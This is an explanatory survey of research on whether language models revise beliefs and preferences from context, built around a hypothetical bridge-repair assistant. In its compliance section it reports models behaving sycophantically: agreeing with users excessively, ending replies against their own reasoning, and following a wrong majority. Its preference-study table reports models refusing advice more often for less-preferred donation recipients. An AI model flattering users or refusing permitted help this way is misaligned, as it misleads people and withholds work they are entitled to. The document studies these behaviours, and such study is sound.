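### When a disguise fails

Models can often recognise something from its description even when its name has been replaced. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaced names in training text with placeholders, but its software missed 10% to 13% of them, and descriptions could reveal the rest. The paper gives the example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, born in an island state. Akke and colleagues kept the real names of amino acids in the alias prompt because they found amino acids too easy to recognise from any description. For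 the protein problems, then, similar scores with the default and alias prompts provide little evidence about the effect of names.

Experimenters can check whether a model recognizes what they have disguised. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) masks company texts and then tests whether a model can still identify the company. If it can, the procedure paraphrases the text and tests again, for up to three rounds with increasingly aggressive masking. The bridge experimenter could ask the model in a separate conversation what varn and tesk might stand for. If it often guesses safety and traffic, the invented names don't hide the real attributes. A wrong guess could also matter, because a model that takes varn to mean profit will apply its default about profit.

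No alias is completely neutral either. A made-up word may sound pleasant, and models may favour "plan A" because it comes first. Varying the aliases keeps any one association from always favouring the same answer, though it doesn't remove the association. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) prepared five fictional substitutes for every name, so that each set formed a consistent invented world. Akke and colleagues reshuffled their labels and the order of the options between runs.

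Removing names can also remove information that the task requires. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some benchmark questions became impossible to answer without the names, while other scores improved by chance. A drop in performance after names are disguised therefore doesn't measure only the prior.

### What the disguised bridge can't show

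The loss of meaning is more serious for preferences. People care about safety because collapsing bridges kill people, but nobody, including the model, has any reason to care about an invented attribute like varn. If the model follows a client's taste for varn, it has shown that it can form a belief about the client from a pattern in choices and apply it. It hasn't given up a preference of its own, because it never had one about varn.

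Explaining what varn does would bring back the model's preference, but probably its default as well. Suppose that in an invented world one repair method protects workers and another keeps the ferries running. Only the surface details are unfamiliar, so a model that puts safety first could do so there too. A test that better excludes the default is therefore less like actual use of the assistant, where the client's file will say "safety" and "traffic" in plain words.

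Running both versions eases the trade-off. If the model learns from the record about varn but ignores the same record about traffic, its default is probably the obstacle. If it fails at both, it may be unable to use such records. If it succeeds only in the named version, the familiar words may have helped it understand the record, or it may have repeated its default. Testing it with records that point in each direction would distinguish these two explanations. The experimenter still needs the named version to predict how the assistant would treat real bridge owners.

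## Whether a changed answer shows a changed belief

An experimenter who has balanced the frames, added distractors and checked the starting share can rule out the default as the cause of a result. If the bridge model still recommends the less disruptive plan more often after a traffic record than after a safety record, the client's choices caused the difference. But the model's preferences and beliefs may not have changed. The model may have given the answer the prompt seemed to call for (compliance), or repeated whatever the record mentions most or last (copying). It may also have changed its answer to one question but not to any related one (a local change).

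Five tests help to separate these explanations from revision:

| Test | In the bridge experiment | Result that counts against revision |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | After the traffic record, show an equally strong safety record | The safety share doesn't return to its starting level |
| Order | Shuffle the client's choices | The share depends on which choice comes first or last |
| Transfer | Ask about closing a tunnel for cleaning, in words the record never used | The share is back at the default |
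| Delay | Put an unrelated conversation between the record and the question | The share is back at the default |
| Action | Let the model hire a contractor | It recommends one plan and hires for the other |

In the reversal test, an ideal observer who starts at 80% for safety drops to 64% after two choices for traffic and returns to 80% after two choices for safety. A model that uses only the latest record would end at 90%, and one that repeats its previous answer would stay at 64%.

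The transfer test is the most useful test for ruling out copying, because the record contains no answer about tunnels to copy. It works only if the client's preference also covers tunnels. Someone who hates lane closures on a commuter bridge may not mind closing a quiet tunnel at night, and a model shouldn't fail the test for an answer that reflects this difference.

### Compliance

Psychologists call the features of an experiment that reveal to participants what the researcher hopes to find "demand characteristics". *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) traces the term to Orne in 1962 and cites a later test by Mummolo and Peterson, in which telling people the hypothesis didn't change the results across more than 12,000 participants. This finding is less reassuring for language models, since gpt-oss-120B went along with a wrong majority only when the prompt named Asch's experiment.

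Sometimes compliance is visible in the text. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a paper on models' excessive agreement with users (sycophancy), describes replies in which the reasoning supports one conclusion but the reply ends with the opposite answer. The Asch replies from gpt-oss-120B were similar. Bose cautions that such text is a model-generated explanation and may not describe how the model reached its answer. Still, the text makes it unlikely that the model had simply misjudged the line in the Asch task.

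All five tests can miss compliance. A model that uses the record to guess which answer the experimenter wants will reverse its answer when the record reverses, and it may also hire the matching contractor. Varying the hint and the record separately is safer. After each kind of record, the prompt could add a hint that the experimenter expects the model to choose traffic, or a hint that the experimenter expects it to choose safety. If the model chooses traffic 60% of the time with the first hint and 25% with the second, regardless of the record, it is following the hint.

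Compliance is a bigger problem for claims about the model's own preference than for claims about the client. A model that recommends the less disruptive plan because the client would want it has still worked out what the client wants, but it hasn't changed its own preference about bridges.

A user's opinion can be evidence, so not every shift towards it is sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) therefore measures sycophancy after accounting for the shift that rational updating would produce. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as updating towards the user's beliefs more than those beliefs justify as evidence. It also found that reducing sycophancy made models less responsive to context in general. Retraining a model to remove compliance could therefore remove some of its ability to learn from context.

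### Rearranging the same evidence

Igoe and colleagues ran versions of the order and reversal tests in their study of biological hypotheses. Like the martingale test, these tests check a model's consistency without requiring the right answer.

The order test put one strong supporting result in first, fourth, seventh or tenth place among nine neutral ones. It took the model's belief when that result came first and subtracted its average belief across the three later positions. The other test paired a supporting result with its mirror image, an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. The model saw each result alone and then both together, in both orders. If the model weighs evidence consistently, the update from the pair should equal the sum of the two single updates.

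The results are in decibans, a scale on which 10 points multiply the odds by ten:

| Model | Extra effect of coming first | Gap between the pair and the sum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |

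Ibis0 is the team's own set of models, trained from Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities. The classifier version outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text.

The order effects are small, since even the largest, 1.01 decibans, would only move a belief from 50% to 56%. The gaps in the last column matter more. Qwen3 without reasoning had a gap of 7.54 decibans, which would move a belief from 50% to 85%, so its responses to the single results didn't predict its response to a conflicting pair. The classifier made the most accurate forecasts of all the models but was still inconsistent, with the largest order effect and the second-largest gap.

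Consistency also doesn't guarantee learning, since a model that ignored every result would score zero in both columns. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent and did use the results, but its updates were too large. Bayes' rule also requires the two updates to add up only if the results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, and the results of two bridge repairs that the client chose at the same meeting might not be.

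### When the latest preference should win

When a user changes their mind, the order of their statements ought to matter. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,200 dialogues. In each, a user states a preference about meals, music or ways of learning, revises it one to six times, and then asks the model for the current one. In one dialogue, the user switches from visual learning to reading, but Qwen2.5 7B still answers "visual".

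Qwen gave the current preference in 471 dialogues and an old one in 589. In 76 it named a preference of another kind, such as music instead of meals, and the other 64 answers fitted none of these groups. But half the dialogues contained a trap, a later turn in which the user was "still thinking about" an old choice. A reasonable listener might take that as a change of heart. Guo and colleagues therefore reworded the turn and tested these 600 dialogues again, with GPT-4o for comparison. The table gives the share of answers that named an old preference:

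| Later turn | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Still thinking about the old choice | 84.8% | 19.0% |
| The old choice is no longer current | 25.5% | 0% |
| Neutral text | 17.0% | 2.8% |

The ambiguous wording caused much of the original failure, but not all of it. In a separate test on the other 600 dialogues, moving a clearly outdated mention closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old answers wherever the mention was placed. A bridge record that ends by recalling what the client used to want could have a similar effect on a weak model.

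These errors look like copying. In a simpler task that kept assigning new values to a variable, all 333 of Qwen's errors were values from the prompt, and all but two of them were old values of that variable. Contextual entrainment would also favour words already in the prompt. Correct answers could come from copying too, since the current preference is also in the prompt. Asking for the preference directly is therefore a poor test of whether a model can use it.

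A better test requires a decision that the conversation never states. In another part of the study, models had to book a venue, caterer and shuttle, or schedule two sessions, under requirements that had changed during the conversation. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 found the best option in 88 to 95 of the 96 prompts that included the full history. Newer models can evidently apply updated requirements, not just repeat them, at least when the rules are explicit.

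Models can still lose track of the current state when the history is complicated. After 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol named the item in a given slot correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 (nine of its other replies hit the length limit). Both got all 40 right when the prompt gave the final contents of every slot. In the delay test, if the text between the record and the question changes the facts, a wrong answer may show that the model couldn't work out the current state, so that text should have nothing to do with the client.

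A change that works at first can also fail later in the conversation. In Pythia 160M, a very small open model, Guo and colleagues replaced one internal component of the update with its counterpart from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came in between. That text included another mention of the old value, so the delay alone may not explain the drop.

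### Statements and actions

In their study of accumulated context, Geng and colleagues compared models' stated views with their actions. For the debates and persuasion attempts, they used 30 safety requests and 30 moral dilemmas, with three runs of each. For reading and web research, they used 51 political questions and texts of up to 80,000 words. The models acted by choosing tools, and GPT-5 mini judged which view each choice reflected.

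With only two possible answers per question, a model that responded at random the second time would change half of its answers. GPT-5's 54.7% shift after debates could therefore reflect confusion as much as persuasion. Some answers would also change if the questions were just asked again. Attempts to persuade it with facts changed 72.7% of its answers, which is harder to explain by confusion or repeated asking.

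After debates, GPT-5's answers on a scale from 0 to 100 moved an average of 29.2 points away from the side it first took. A move from 80 to 50 would be about that large and would leave a model neutral, so the average doesn't show that GPT-5 adopted the opposing view.

GPT-5 changed its stated answers 61% to 73% of the time when another model tried to persuade it, depending on the technique. Its actions changed 40% to 44% of the time across these techniques. After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated answers and 9.9% of its actions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 9.5% and 23.6%. An experimenter who only asked questions would have missed most of these changes in actions, though some may be ordinary variation in which tool a model picks.

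A model may change its statements and its actions equally often without changing them together. It could change its answers in 40% of cases and its actions in a different 40%. The experimenter has to compare the two case by case, and should count a revision only when both move in the same direction in the same case.

According to Geng and colleagues, reading conservative or progressive texts in the reading experiment moved the models' stated beliefs towards the politics of the text. Conservative texts moved them further, probably because the models already leaned progressive and had more room to move in the conservative direction.

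That result suggests that the content mattered, but a second check makes it less clear which content did. The researchers blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. On a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers with the full text and 83% to 90% without those sentences. They conclude that the broader context caused the shift more than specific information did. A model could have inferred a view on gun control from a book's general outlook, which would count as using evidence, or it could have started to answer in the book's voice. Asking again after an unrelated conversation might help distinguish these possibilities, but the study measured beliefs only right after the reading.

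### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how far a preference reaches without trying to change it. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between 72 possible recipients of donations, in all 2,556 pairs, and to rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings agreed closely in every model (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). The researchers then looked for signs of the same preferences in separate conversations:

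| Behaviour | Relationship with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to choose | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give advice more often for less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for a recipient | Two models positive, one negative, two unclear |
| Success on longer tasks with tools | No significant difference |

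The advice results are impressive but unsurprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt for the pairs also said the user knew the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to rely on their own preferences. On the reading questions, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients, even in the model with the strongest correlation.

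The longer tasks are weak evidence either way because Slama and colleagues tried only each model's five most and five least preferred recipients. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs a task done. People, too, can work as hard for a charity they dislike as for one they like. So a model that fails the action test may still have the preference, and the test should use an action that the preference would normally affect, such as hiring the contractor for the chosen plan. Doing the engineering calculations more carefully for that plan probably isn't such an action.

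The study is also correlational. A revision experiment would have to use evidence to change a model's ranking and then check whether its donation advice changed to match. If the advice still followed the old ranking, the change would seem limited to the ranking itself.

### The dispute over the word "belief"

Whether a model that passes every test has beliefs depends on what a belief is. On one view, belief requires only a stable pattern of choices that responds to evidence. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On the closely related interpretationist view, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief.

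Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned that idea into an experiment. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They used some of a model's answers about a case to infer a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers about the case.

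For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate for types of decision and areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the method. A model that merely copied phrases or complied with each prompt separately would be hard to predict this well. Weaker models were less predictable, and presenting the same odds as a bet could change their decisions.

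The method could be used for a strong version of the transfer test, in which an experimenter asks the bridge model a dozen varied questions about the client before and after the record. If the model's belief has changed, one number should account for the change in all the answers, whereas a local change would affect only a few. Smolin and Wilder didn't test this because their cases stayed the same throughout.

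They also found that a belief may depend on the conversation as much as on the model. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers from two fresh conversations can therefore differ without any new evidence, so a before-and-after comparison needs many conversations for both the before and the after.

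Critics of the first view say that choices alone cannot establish belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a system can represent something without believing it. Beliefs are supposed to be true, but someone who imagines a collapsed bridge hasn't made a mistake if the bridge is standing. A model playing a client who cares about traffic might, like an actor, answer a dozen questions consistently without believing anything about a real client.

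*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly argues that, when looking for beliefs inside a model, coherence is necessary but not sufficient, because other things, such as what most Westerners believe, are also coherent. The bridge model could likewise keep track of what a typical client with this record would want, or what the experimenter expects. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Even supporters of the first view need more than a few answers to show a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines belief behaviourally but warns that a model's answers to questions give only a narrow view of what it believes.

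The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same answer. When Qwen named an old preference, Guo and colleagues could still read the current one from its internal activity. A simple classifier gave the current preference an average probability of 84.8%, compared with 3% to 6% when trained on shuffled labels. Someone who looks only at choices would say Qwen believed the user still wanted the old option, while someone who looks for belief inside the model might say it had the right belief but failed to use it. However, finding information in a model doesn't prove that the model treats it as true.

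In this case, both sides can agree that the update left a trace in the model and that the answer didn't follow it. In the bridge experiment, they can agree that the client's choices changed the recommendations, by how much, and whether the change carried over to tunnels, lasted through an unrelated conversation and affected which contractor the model hired. These findings about causes and behaviour are enough to predict how the assistant will treat a client. On the first view, they also show that the assistant now believes the client cares most about traffic. The second view requires further evidence of that belief, which none of the five tests provides.
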